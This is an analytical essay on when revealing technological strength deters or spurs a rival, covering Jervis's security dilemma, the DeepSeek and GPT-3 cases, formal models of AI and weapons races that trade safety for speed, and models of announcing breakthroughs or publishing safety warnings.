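# When Revealing Strength Speeds Up a Race Instead of Deterring the Rival

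## How revealing strength can deter a rival or spur it on

States and companies that compete over a technology learn about each other's strength from weapons tests, product launches, published papers and leaks. A capability revelation is any such event, intended or not, that shows one competitor what another can do. The revealing side often hopes that its rival will give up, hold back or negotiate. Sometimes the rival becomes alarmed and speeds up instead, as Germany is usually said to have done after Britain launched the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906, and the United States after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957.

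The same revelation can spur one rival and deter another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that quickly drew comparisons with the leading American ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised it and promised that "we will pull up some releases", as The Hill reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. Kai-Fu Lee's Chinese start-up, 01.AI, instead stopped training its own models and began adapting DeepSeek's for business clients. Lee argued in The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* (2025) that only a developer with hundreds of millions of users could justify the expense of training. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) credited DeepSeek with both a shakeout among Chinese developers and faster development worldwide.

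### The security dilemma

A rival can speed up without being hostile or foolish. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave the classic explanation that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they arm too. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that the fleet posed no mortal danger to Germany because no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that it still threatened their colonies and merchant ships.

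Jervis works the problem out with simple games in which each of two sides chooses between arming and holding back. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters eat well if they all help to trap a stag, but anyone who runs off after a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. Each side likes mutual restraint best, and will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each side would most like to arm alone, and arming pays whatever the other does. In Chicken, mutual arming is the worst outcome for both. Written out, the rankings give the rival these best replies:

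| Game | Rival's ranking, best to worst | If it expects restraint | If it expects arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | both hold back; arm alone; both arm; hold back alone | hold back | arm |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | arm alone; both hold back; both arm; hold back alone | arm | arm |
| Chicken | arm alone; both hold back; hold back alone; both arm | arm | hold back |

Suppose a display of strength convinces the rival that the revealing side intends to keep arming. In Chicken, the rival backs down. In the Stag Hunt, the same belief makes the rival arm, although it would have preferred not to. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, the display changes nothing because the rival was going to arm anyway. Much of the disagreement about displays of strength is about which of these games the two sides are in.

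Governments sometimes reason this way in writing, though not always well. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum that ranked three possible outcomes of railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan (Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build) but omitted a fourth, that neither builds.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research institute RAND, applies the same kind of reasoning to a race for AI that could substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Each of two countries picks either an ordinary programme or an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. Both become more likely to accelerate when the benefit of arriving first outweighs the perceived dangers of haste. The basic version of the model gives both countries the same information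 from the start, so it can't show how either would react to learning the other's strength.

How a state reacts to news of a rival's advance also depends on what it would lose by falling behind. In Jervis's view, the fear of being the only side to hold back drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state with a wide margin of safety can wait for clearer evidence, while one without it has to act on the first ambiguous sign. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could live with a Soviet lead for a while, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

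### Two models with opposite advice

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two models of how wars begin. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates other states' will to fight, perhaps because they offered compromises that looked like weakness. The remedy is deterrence, which means making the rival hold back because acting or competing now seems hopeless or likely to bring it too much harm. In the spiral model, based on the First World War, two states could have settled their differences, but each sees the other as a menace and relies on threats that confirm the other's fears.

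A government with a new weapon that its rival does not know about must decide whether to reveal it. Under the deterrence model, it should show the weapon, because a rival that thinks the government is weak will push further. Under the spiral model, it should keep the weapon secret, or at least pair the display with some sign of goodwill, because a frightened rival will build a weapon of its own. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, summarizes the advice as sticks being safer in the deterrence model and carrots in the spiral model. The choice matters because the wrong one often brings on the behaviour it was supposed to prevent.

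Jervis argues that supporters of the two models disagree mostly about the intentions of a particular rival, rather than about which model is true. An expansionist state reads restraint as weakness, while a state that only wants to be safe reads a build-up as preparation for attack. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout adds the case of an aggressor that does not see itself as one. Such a state takes firmness for unprovoked hostility, so conciliation may be safer even though its aims are large. The right policy therefore depends partly on what the rival believes about itself, which is hard for outsiders to know. Jervis's 1976 book, which Domsalla excerpts in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, contains advice useful to both camps, which is to say in advance what the rival could do that would count against their view of it.

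Governments are bad at judging how much they alarm their rivals. The American official Richard Perle reasoned that, when in doubt about Soviet intentions, the United States should build up its arms, since the worst possible result was wasted money. That holds only if a peaceful Soviet Union would not have responded to the buildup. In 1950, as American troops in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention because he assumed China knew it had nothing to fear, but China intervened. Jervis recounts that American leaders then attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility, and so drew no lesson about their own advance. But sympathy for a rival's fears can also mislead. British leaders in the 1930s, with 1914 in mind, believed that Hitler had limited grievances.

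### What the rival learns

A rival can learn four things from a revelation: that something is possible, how to do it, how large the gap is, and what the other side intends. Some of these can deter the rival, while others can spur it on.

News that something is possible mostly pushes a capable rival to catch up, because it removes much of the risk of spending money on something that won't work. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published in May 2020, is a well-studied example. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the biggest accelerator of similar models elsewhere, ahead of sponsored computing power and free software tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but they seem to have lacked the conviction that such a model would be worth building. DeepMind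 had a better one within seven months. The study estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months to make the discovery, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months. However, the study looks at models that somebody built, so a company that dropped its own plans after seeing GPT-3 would hardly show up in it.

Revealing how a system was built makes it cheaper for rivals to copy. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeeded two years later. The computing for its final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for the original. Better chips explain part of the drop, and Rethink Priorities also credits published insights and software with making replication easier. A determined rival can sometimes work out a method without being told. OpenAI was first to develop models that reason step by step and did not show users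 the reasoning, yet DeepSeek found its own way to produce such reasoning, according to The News International's *China's AI gap with US shrinks to three months*.

Anyone could build on DeepSeek's models for free, which left 01.AI with less reason to make its own. Lee therefore retreated partly because a free substitute existed and partly because he discovered that DeepSeek was strong, so his retreat is not a clear case of revealed strength discouraging a rival.

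A competitor that learns it is far behind may cut its effort or leave the race, which economists call the discouragement effect. A contestable lead, one small enough that the rival can hope to overtake the leader, encourages more effort. Whether a lead is contestable depends on the rival's resources as well as the time gap. Lee estimated that China was three months behind the United States, but he still pulled his own company, with about 200 employees, out of training large models. Alibaba and ByteDance could justify the cost, he told The Decoder's readers, and "the rest of us can't". Access to computing power was also the main obstacle for imitators in the GPT-3 cases.

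Even a hopeless gap does not guarantee that a rival will stop competing. Japan's leaders in 1941 overrated their chances, but Jervis judged that they did not need to expect victory in order to attack, because they saw giving up their domination of China as equivalent to giving up national survival. A state that believes its existence is at stake may go on competing at odds that would drive out any company, since it cannot change its business as a start-up can.

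That belief depends on the fourth kind of news, about intentions, and a display of capability reveals little about them. The rival judges them by what it already believes. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed, but not when Germany did. If a rival expects hostility, a display of strength pushes it towards arming. Evidence of peaceful aims reassures a rival that only wants safety, although it may tempt a greedy one. Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because new weapons attract more attention than restraint. In the 1980s, for example, few Western analysts remarked that a Soviet strategic build-up had failed to happen. A rival is thus likely to suspect hostile intentions even before it sees a display of strength.

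### Who gains from the alarm

A rival is also made up of people with different interests. Armed services, weapons makers and laboratories can expect more money when the other side looks strong. Jervis observes that cooperation is especially hard where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves, and easier where urgent needs at home compete for the money. A revelation can tip that balance without changing anyone's mind about the adversary, by giving people who already wanted a weapons programme the votes to pass it.

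The people who report a rival's display of strength to a cabinet or a board have a reason to present it in the worst light, because alarm can help them win funding. Even if they believe everything they say, they can cause more alarm than the display warranted. The size of the response therefore reflects the competition for budgets as much as the rival's capability.

### Escalation against a baseline

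Escalation means that the rival spends more, moves faster or takes more risks than it would have without the revelation. If a country approves funding for ten missiles, then receives frightening news about its opponent's strength, and still builds only ten, it has not escalated.

The case of 01.AI shows that a company's retreat can look like a response to a rival's release even when much of it came first. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (2026) says that Lee "conceded the model race after DeepSeek". But Lee had described much of the retreat on 7 January 2025, before R1 came out, in an interview published in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot* (2025). The company had begun moving its large-model teams to Alibaba in mid-December, after months of planning. It still planned to train its own models,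 up to the size of its existing Yi-Lightning. R1 therefore cannot explain why 01.AI gave up the largest models. At most it explains why the company later dropped its own models altogether, a step Lee linked to a surge of demand for DeepSeek among Chinese chief executives in late January. Similarly, Altman's promise to "pull up" OpenAI's releases implies an earlier schedule, and only that schedule could show whether any release moved.

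A series of moves and countermoves can look like a spiral even when the rivals' aims would have clashed anyway. The United States and Japan exchanged threats and sanctions through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and Pearl Harbor, but Jervis thinks the exchange mostly revealed aims that were already incompatible. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet thought that Britain and France blundered into it because each was alarmed by the other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the beginning.

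The first check on any claim of escalation is the date of the decision, which may come months before the public announcement. Earlier plans and budgets give only a rough baseline, because plans slip and governments revise them for unrelated reasons. Internal documents show the reasons people gave when they were not addressing voters or investors, but Jervis warns that leaders' real beliefs are hard to separate from the ones they want others to think they hold, and that some people form their beliefs afterwards to fit what they have done.

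Formal models can show which response follows from which assumptions, but not whether real governments and companies meet those assumptions. Experiments can isolate the effect of learning that one is behind, because the experimenter controls who is told, though participants do not risk losing a country or a company. Historical cases involve real stakes, but they cannot show what the same rival would have done at the time if it had not learned it was behind.

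## Models of a race in which rivals learn how far apart they are

A rival's willingness to take risks affects how small a lead must be for the rival to contest it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quantify this with a model of two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each can go faster by neglecting safety, and an accident would harm both. They solve the model with and without knowledge of the rival's strength, so comparing the solutions shows what revealing capabilities changes.

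Emery-Xu and colleagues generalize the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In the 2016 model, the better performer always wins, and a race between bitter enemies is more dangerous when each side knows the other's capability. In the generalized model, luck also affects who wins, and this finding holds only for some races.

### Trading safety for speed

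Each state starts with a random capability, x, which stands for lasting advantages such as wealth and military spending. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each state then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that state builds the technology. Safety reduces performance one for one, so performance is x − s. A state with a capability of 2 performs at 1 if it takes every precaution and at 2 if it takes none.

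Decisiveness, m, measures how reliably a state with a small advantage in performance wins the race. A state that outperforms its rival by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)). With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50.

Only the winner builds the technology. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both sides. If one side wins without a disaster, the other gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much a side loses when its rival wins instead. When η is 0.9, a rival's success is worth 0.1, hardly better than a disaster, and when η is close to 0, a side hardly cares who wins.

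Enmity here covers both old hostility and the size of the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Even bitter rivals would not cut many corners to be first to build a new fighter jet, because the loser would be only slightly worse off. For AI, the size of the prize is in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AI as good as the best humans at every mental task could dominate the others. If they are right, η is lower than people assume when they describe a race for survival.

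Emery-Xu and colleagues solve their model of the race under three conditions. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, each knows only its own (private information). In the third, each knows its own and its rival's (public information). Revealing capabilities moves a race from private to public information.

### When both sides know the gap

The public case is simple to solve when m is so large that the better performer is certain to win. Suppose η is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.45. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can draw level only by choosing s − 0.45. Overtaking is then worth about s − 0.45 to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth 0.1 × s. These are equal at s = 0.5. If the leader chose a higher s, the laggard would gain by cutting corners to overtake, so the leader chooses 0.5 and accepts an even chance of disaster.

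The same reasoning gives the general rule. The leader's safety is the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is (1 − η) times the leader's. With η = 0.9:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster when the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 10% | 0 |

So in a fully decisive race, a lead is contestable whenever it is smaller than η, and a state that hates losing more will contest a larger lead. At η = 0.3, the gap of 0.45 would carry no risk.

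The laggard takes few precautions even when the gap is wide. Its safety never rises above 1 − η, which is 10% here, so it would run at least a 90% risk of disaster if it won. A lopsided race is safe because the leader can take every precaution and the laggard never builds anything. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser run dangerous tests as well, the overall risk goes up.

### Secrecy compared with publicity

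A state that knows only its own capability has to guess whether it is ahead. In the same limit of very high m, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, states with a capability of 1.9 or more take every precaution because they expect to be ahead of most rivals they might face, while weaker states take more risks.

Revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk. If two states have capabilities of 2.0 and 2.1, both are fully careful under secrecy and there is no risk. Once they learn that they are only 0.1 apart, the leader cuts its safety to 11%, and the risk rises to 89%. If the capabilities are 0.2 and 1.2, the stronger state is unsure of its position under secrecy, and the risk is 37%. Once the capabilities are public, the stronger state knows that its rival cannot overcome its lead of 1.0, and the risk falls to zero.

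Whether publicity raises or lowers the average risk depends on μ, the spread of capabilities. When μ = 3, a race under secrecy is dangerous only if both states' capabilities are below 1.9, which happens in about 40% of races. In those races the stronger state's capability averages two-thirds of 1.9, so the risk averages one-third, and the overall risk is about 13%. Under publicity, a race is dangerous if the gap is below 0.9, which happens in 51% of races. Small gaps are slightly more common than large ones, so the risk in those races averages a little over half, and the overall risk is 27%. Publicity roughly doubles the risk because many pairs of strong states that would have been careful under secrecy become less careful when they learn how close they are.

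With μ = 1, no state is strong enough to feel safe under secrecy. The stronger state's capability averages two-thirds, which gives a safety level of 35% and a risk of 65%. Under publicity, the gap averages one-third, which gives a safety level of 37% and a risk of 63%. Publicity could reduce the states' caution only a little, because they were already reckless under secrecy.

| What the states know | Average risk, μ = 1 | Average risk, μ = 3 |
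|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 44% | 0 |
| Their own only | 65% | 13% |
| Both | 63% | 27% |

In general, the average public risk is η/μ − η²/(3μ²) when μ is at least η. The private risk is (1 + η)²/(3μ²) when μ is at least 1 + η, and 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) when μ is smaller. A state that cannot tell whether it is strong or weak has no special reason to gamble, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that total ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, as in the first row of the table.

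Publicity becomes safer than secrecy as races become less decisive. When both states know the gap and it is small enough to contest, they end up performing almost equally well, and a little extra speed matters most in such close races. An extra hundredth of a unit of performance adds about five percentage points to the chance of winning when m is 20, but only one when m is 4. The benefit of cutting corners therefore shrinks quickly as m falls, and both states become more careful. Under secrecy, a state must also allow for lopsided races, where a little extra speed adds little to the chance of winning even when m is high, so safety improves more slowly. Weak states, which cut the most corners under secrecy, also start to win some races by luck as m falls.

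In simulations with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publicity is riskier than secrecy when m is above about 6, and secrecy is riskier when m is below that. At m = 6, a competitor with a performance advantage of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. The result is sensitive to the values chosen, since the formulas for a fully decisive race with the same μ and η give almost the same risk, 49%, under publicity and secrecy.

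Decisiveness is hard to measure in a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become surer of what remains to be done, which would favour openness early in a race and secrecy near the end. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It greatly increased spending, and later carried out the first test although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also gone to war with Germany by then, so greater enmity could explain the change.

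### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with a two-by-two table of historical cases. Each entry gives the level of risk that they think the laggard took:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: race for intercontinental missiles |
| **Public information** | High: space race | Low: Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

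The treaty entry depends on everyone knowing roughly how far ahead the nuclear powers are. A state that started a weapons programme could not win the race, so most states accept help with peaceful nuclear technology instead. Even Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build a bomb, do not take the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat North Korea as an exception explained by high enmity.

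The treaty fits the general idea of discouragement better than it fits the model. States that stay out of the nuclear race gain technology and avoid punishment, but the model includes neither incentive, and both of its states have to race. In the model, a laggard that knows it is far behind is careful only if enmity or the decisiveness of the race is low, and it still chooses a very low level of safety when both are high.

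South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 until it dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. It assembled and stored its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. It refused international inspections of its reactors, and the United States was suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy with sparing South Africa a race and a harsher international response.

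The South African entry is the weakest of the four. Emery-Xu and colleagues name the United States and the Soviet Union as the hostile powers, and South Africa was far behind both, so it is hard to see why the gap counts as small. Their evidence also concerns how other countries reacted, whereas the table is supposed to show how much risk the laggard took. The case mainly shows that a state can avoid punishment by hiding a weapons programme, and it doesn't show what a close competitor would have done if it had known.

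Both high-risk entries come from the American response to Soviet rocketry in the late 1950s. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the gap in satellites as small because the United States launched its own four months after Sputnik, but the gap in missiles as large because the US Air Force believed it was. If beliefs are what matter, a laggard convinced that it was far behind resembles the model's public case with a wide gap, where risk should be low according to the table. The table illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because it has only one case in each cell and the people who built the model chose the cases.

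### Laggards who gamble

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a fully decisive race is most dangerous when the two sides are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states wait, which changes the result for some races.

In the model, two states always know each other's level of technical knowledge, which runs from 1 to 3. In each period, a state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. A more powerful version gives its owner a better chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster, which is worse for both states than losing. Each state also has a chance of moving up a level every period. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

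If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much of a chance, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version of the technology, and the danger falls if it draws level. If a laggard waits, the leader will probably master the technology first, whereas two states that are level have equal chances of mastering it safely. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is slightly behind near the finish and can win only by cutting a corner. Runners who are neck and neck have less reason to cheat, and those far behind give up.

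The two models therefore make different predictions about what happens when a hostile state that thought it was slightly behind learns that it is level. In a decisive race like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, the news makes both sides cut corners. In the race that Stafford and colleagues describe, it may calm the laggard. The predictions differ because a narrow gap encourages states to take risks if they have to commit themselves now, but gives both of them a reason to be patient if they can wait and learn.

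Sharing knowledge about safety can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues give an example with low enmity and one state ahead. If deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries a risk of more than about 20%, both states can hold back until the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, only the laggard holds back, and below 17% both deploy at once. A modest improvement in safety can thus make a disaster more likely, because states may deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. These results assume that the states settle on the safest behaviour their incentives allow, so real races could be more dangerous.

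### Rivals who watch each other over time

Several models from 2026 apply similar reasoning to companies building advanced AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely once a firm succeeds. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Each firm chooses only once, so none can react to news about another. But the result suggests revealing that an advance is possible could be indirectly dangerous, because the news may attract new competitors.

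A visible launch can also lead a rival to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that firms may delay their own entry to learn from a competitor's experience with a risky product. But firms deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can either race or pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety research.

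Openness matters because each firm restrains itself only if it expects to catch the other cheating. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, and safety research moves at half of top speed. A firm that secretly races for a year then gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. A longer delay before detection makes cheating more tempting. When the risk of disaster is moderate, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. When the risk is low, firms race however open they are, and when it is high, they can hold back even if progress stays hidden for a long time.

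Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organization METR monitor them. The firms in their model start level. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, publicity does the most harm when the states in a decisive race are level. The conclusions differ because those states choose their safety only once and cannot respond to each other's moves. Openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing is also a stable outcome at any length of delay. Even when both firms are otherwise pacing themselves, a firm that is behind races until it catches up.

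Information about a rival's restraint can matter as much as information about its strength. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which each firm decides when to stop developing for good, and its rival learns of this only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would lose ground long before its rival noticed and stopped too.

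Faster news does not always help when firms distrust each other. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational rather than a fanatic who will never stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, two rational firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster, because each loses little by continuing until it sees that the other has stopped. A firm benefits from stopping first and trusting a rational rival to follow only if news takes less than about 0.6 units.

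## Models of the choice to announce progress or issue a warning

The race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues fixes in advance what each side knows. Real companies have some control over this, because they can announce a breakthrough or keep it quiet, and they can warn the public of a danger even though the warning reveals something about their work to competitors. Economists who study patent races have worked out when a firm gains by announcing progress, and a model from November 2026 addresses a similar question about safety warnings.

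### The discouragement effect in a patent race

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms racing for a patent. The first to make two breakthroughs takes the whole prize. At every moment, each firm chooses how hard to work. More effort makes a breakthrough more likely, but doubling the effort quadruples its cost.

A firm's best effort is proportional to what it would gain from its next breakthrough. Suppose that the prize is worth 1, the cost of effort e is ½e², the discount rate is 0.1, and both firms can see each other's progress. Kocourek's equations then give the following values:

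| Who has made the first breakthrough | Value of the firm's position | Firm's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Only the rival | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Only this firm | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Both firms | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by 29% when its rival makes one, which is called the discouragement effect. Before the rival's success, a breakthrough would have put the firm in the lead and raised the value of its position from 0.18 to 0.53. Afterwards, a breakthrough would only bring it level and raise the value from 0.05 to 0.30. A firm that already has a breakthrough raises its effort by almost half when its rival catches up, because it has lost a comfortable lead and has more to gain from finishing.

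If neither firm can see the other's progress, each becomes more convinced over time that its rival has made the first breakthrough. It never becomes certain, because a rival that had made the breakthrough long ago would probably have won by now. As this belief grows, a firm without the breakthrough slows down, and a firm with it works harder.

### When a breakthrough is worth announcing

Kocourek then lets a firm prove that it has made a breakthrough without showing how, as a drug company can by publishing audited trial results without details of the drug. The announcement makes a rival with no breakthrough work less. But a rival that already has one, or makes one later, works harder than it would have if it had not known. The announcer also loses an informational advantage. Once one firm has announced, the other never does, because learning that the race is level would only make the first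 firm work harder.

Whether a firm announces a breakthrough depends on how costly the research is relative to the prize, which Kocourek measures as the cost of effort times the discount rate, divided by the prize. Above about 0.17, a firm announces at once because its rival will probably take a long time to make its own breakthrough. Below about 0.11, it never announces because it expects the rival to catch up soon. In between, each firm would like the other to go first, so it delays or leaves the decision to chance. The example in the table has a value of 0.1, so both firms would keep quiet. A firm gains from announcing only if this measure is high enough and its rival has not already announced. At every value of the measure, firms do better when they can choose whether to disclose than when disclosure is mandatory or impossible.

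A larger prize favours secrecy in Kocourek's model because it makes both firms work harder, so a rival is likely to stay behind for less time. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, also find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs. Companies in such a race may still announce progress to impress customers and investors, whom Kocourek's model leaves out.

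Announcing progress becomes less attractive if it gives away useful knowledge. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, describes a competitor that is discouraged by learning how efficient the other firm is but encouraged by the know-how it also gains. In *Strategic disclosure of intermediate research results* (Gill 2008), a leader sometimes accepts this loss of knowledge and discloses results to show that it is committed to the project, which may make its rival quit. When development is cheap, the leader can have the same effect on the rival without disclosing anything.

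### News that a problem can be solved

In Kocourek's model, the firms know from the start that the research can succeed. When firms do not know this, the rival also learns from an announcement that the problem has a solution, which is encouraging. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that pay to work on a problem that may have no solution. A firm that announces a solution earns a reward, but the rival can then use the solution to work on the final product.

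Firms in this model announce a solution if they find it early, hide it if they find it later, and quit if they have found nothing after long enough. Firms benefit from hiding a late solution because silence discourages the rival. Suppose both firms initially believe there is a 50% chance that the problem is solvable, and that a solvable problem would take either firm a year on average. If firms announce solutions immediately, a year with no announcement lowers that probability to about 12%, while an announcement would raise it to 100%. A firm that succeeds shortly before its rival is due to quit therefore says nothing and waits for the rival to leave.

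Song and Zhao contrast this with an earlier model by Choi, in which one firm's success always helps its rival by showing that the problem is easier than the rival feared. Choi's result depends on firms being unable to hide their successes.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes two papers from 2026 that continue this work. Kocourek and Kováč identify the conditions under which revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang use theory and evidence to study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. They find that firms disclose such milestones when evidence of the lead deters rivals more than evidence of feasibility encourages them.

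### A warning that competitors also read

A firm that cares only about winning has little reason to publish news that would spur its rival, but a laboratory that has found a danger may have reason to publish the evidence so that other people can protect themselves. Ding examines this case, prompted by Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software.

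In the model, a laboratory tests its own system and may find proof of a hazard. If it publishes the proof, defenders can act, for example by patching software. The warning doesn't include how advanced the laboratory is, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor can infer that the laboratory is more likely to be advanced. The competitor then decides whether to keep to its planned schedule or accelerate, perhaps by bringing forward a training run.

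There is some evidence from outside AI that competitors make such inferences. Ding cites a 2025 finding by Heinle and colleagues that companies' short-term earnings forecasts also give some indication of their long-term prospects and prompt rivals to invest.

An "advanced" laboratory here is one that has passed a technical milestone but can still be caught, so its lead is contestable. Accelerating brings the competitor a net gain of

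v − c − h,

where v is the commercial value of moving early, c is the ordinary cost of doing so, and h is the extra risk of rushing once the competitor knows that the hazard is real. If there is no hazard, h drops out. In Ding's numerical example, v is 10 if the laboratory is advanced and 0 if it is not, while c and h are both 3. Before any warning, the competitor thinks an advanced laboratory fairly unlikely and would expect to lose 1.4 by accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule.

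After a warning, the competitor knows that the hazard is real but not whether the laboratory is advanced. If it puts the probability of that at m, it expects to gain 10m − 6 by accelerating, which is worthwhile once m reaches 0.6. The general formula for this threshold, u, is

u = (c + h − v for a less advanced laboratory) / (v for an advanced laboratory − v for a less advanced one).

A warning therefore has two opposing effects on the competitor. Proof of the hazard doubles the cost of accelerating, from 3 to 6, which raises the threshold for accelerating from 0.3 to 0.6. But the warning also suggests progress, which makes the competitor more confident that it has something to catch up with. In the example, 70% of laboratories with proof of a hazard are advanced (q = 0.7). If every laboratory with proof published it, the competitor would accelerate after every warning, because 0.7 exceeds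 the threshold of 0.6.

### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

Some laboratories do not publish because issuing a warning has drawbacks. In the example, checking the evidence and removing sensitive details lowers a laboratory's payoff by between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. If the competitor accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and a less advanced one loses 1. Reporting also brings a return, b, which combines the protection that defenders provide and any outside reward.

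Suppose b is 4. If the competitor never accelerated after a warning, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and accelerating would be worthwhile. If the competitor always accelerated, advanced laboratories would report only when the cost was below 1, while the others would report whenever it was below 3. The advanced laboratories' share of warnings would fall to 44%, and accelerating would no longer be worthwhile.

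The competitor accelerates after 61% of warnings. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the competitor indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating. Among laboratories with proof of a hazard, 18% of the advanced ones report it, compared with 28% of the others. With the same evidence, a laboratory facing a reporting cost of 3 would report the hazard if it were less advanced and keep quiet if it were advanced.

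Ding also solves a version in which the laboratory does not know how much it would cost the competitor to accelerate. Competitors with low costs accelerate and those with high costs do not, so the competitor does not have to choose at random.

When the reward is larger, more laboratories speak, including more of the advanced ones, but the competitor also accelerates more often. If b is 7, the competitor accelerates after every warning. A third of advanced laboratories and half of the others then publish their evidence, because the reward outweighs the certain loss.

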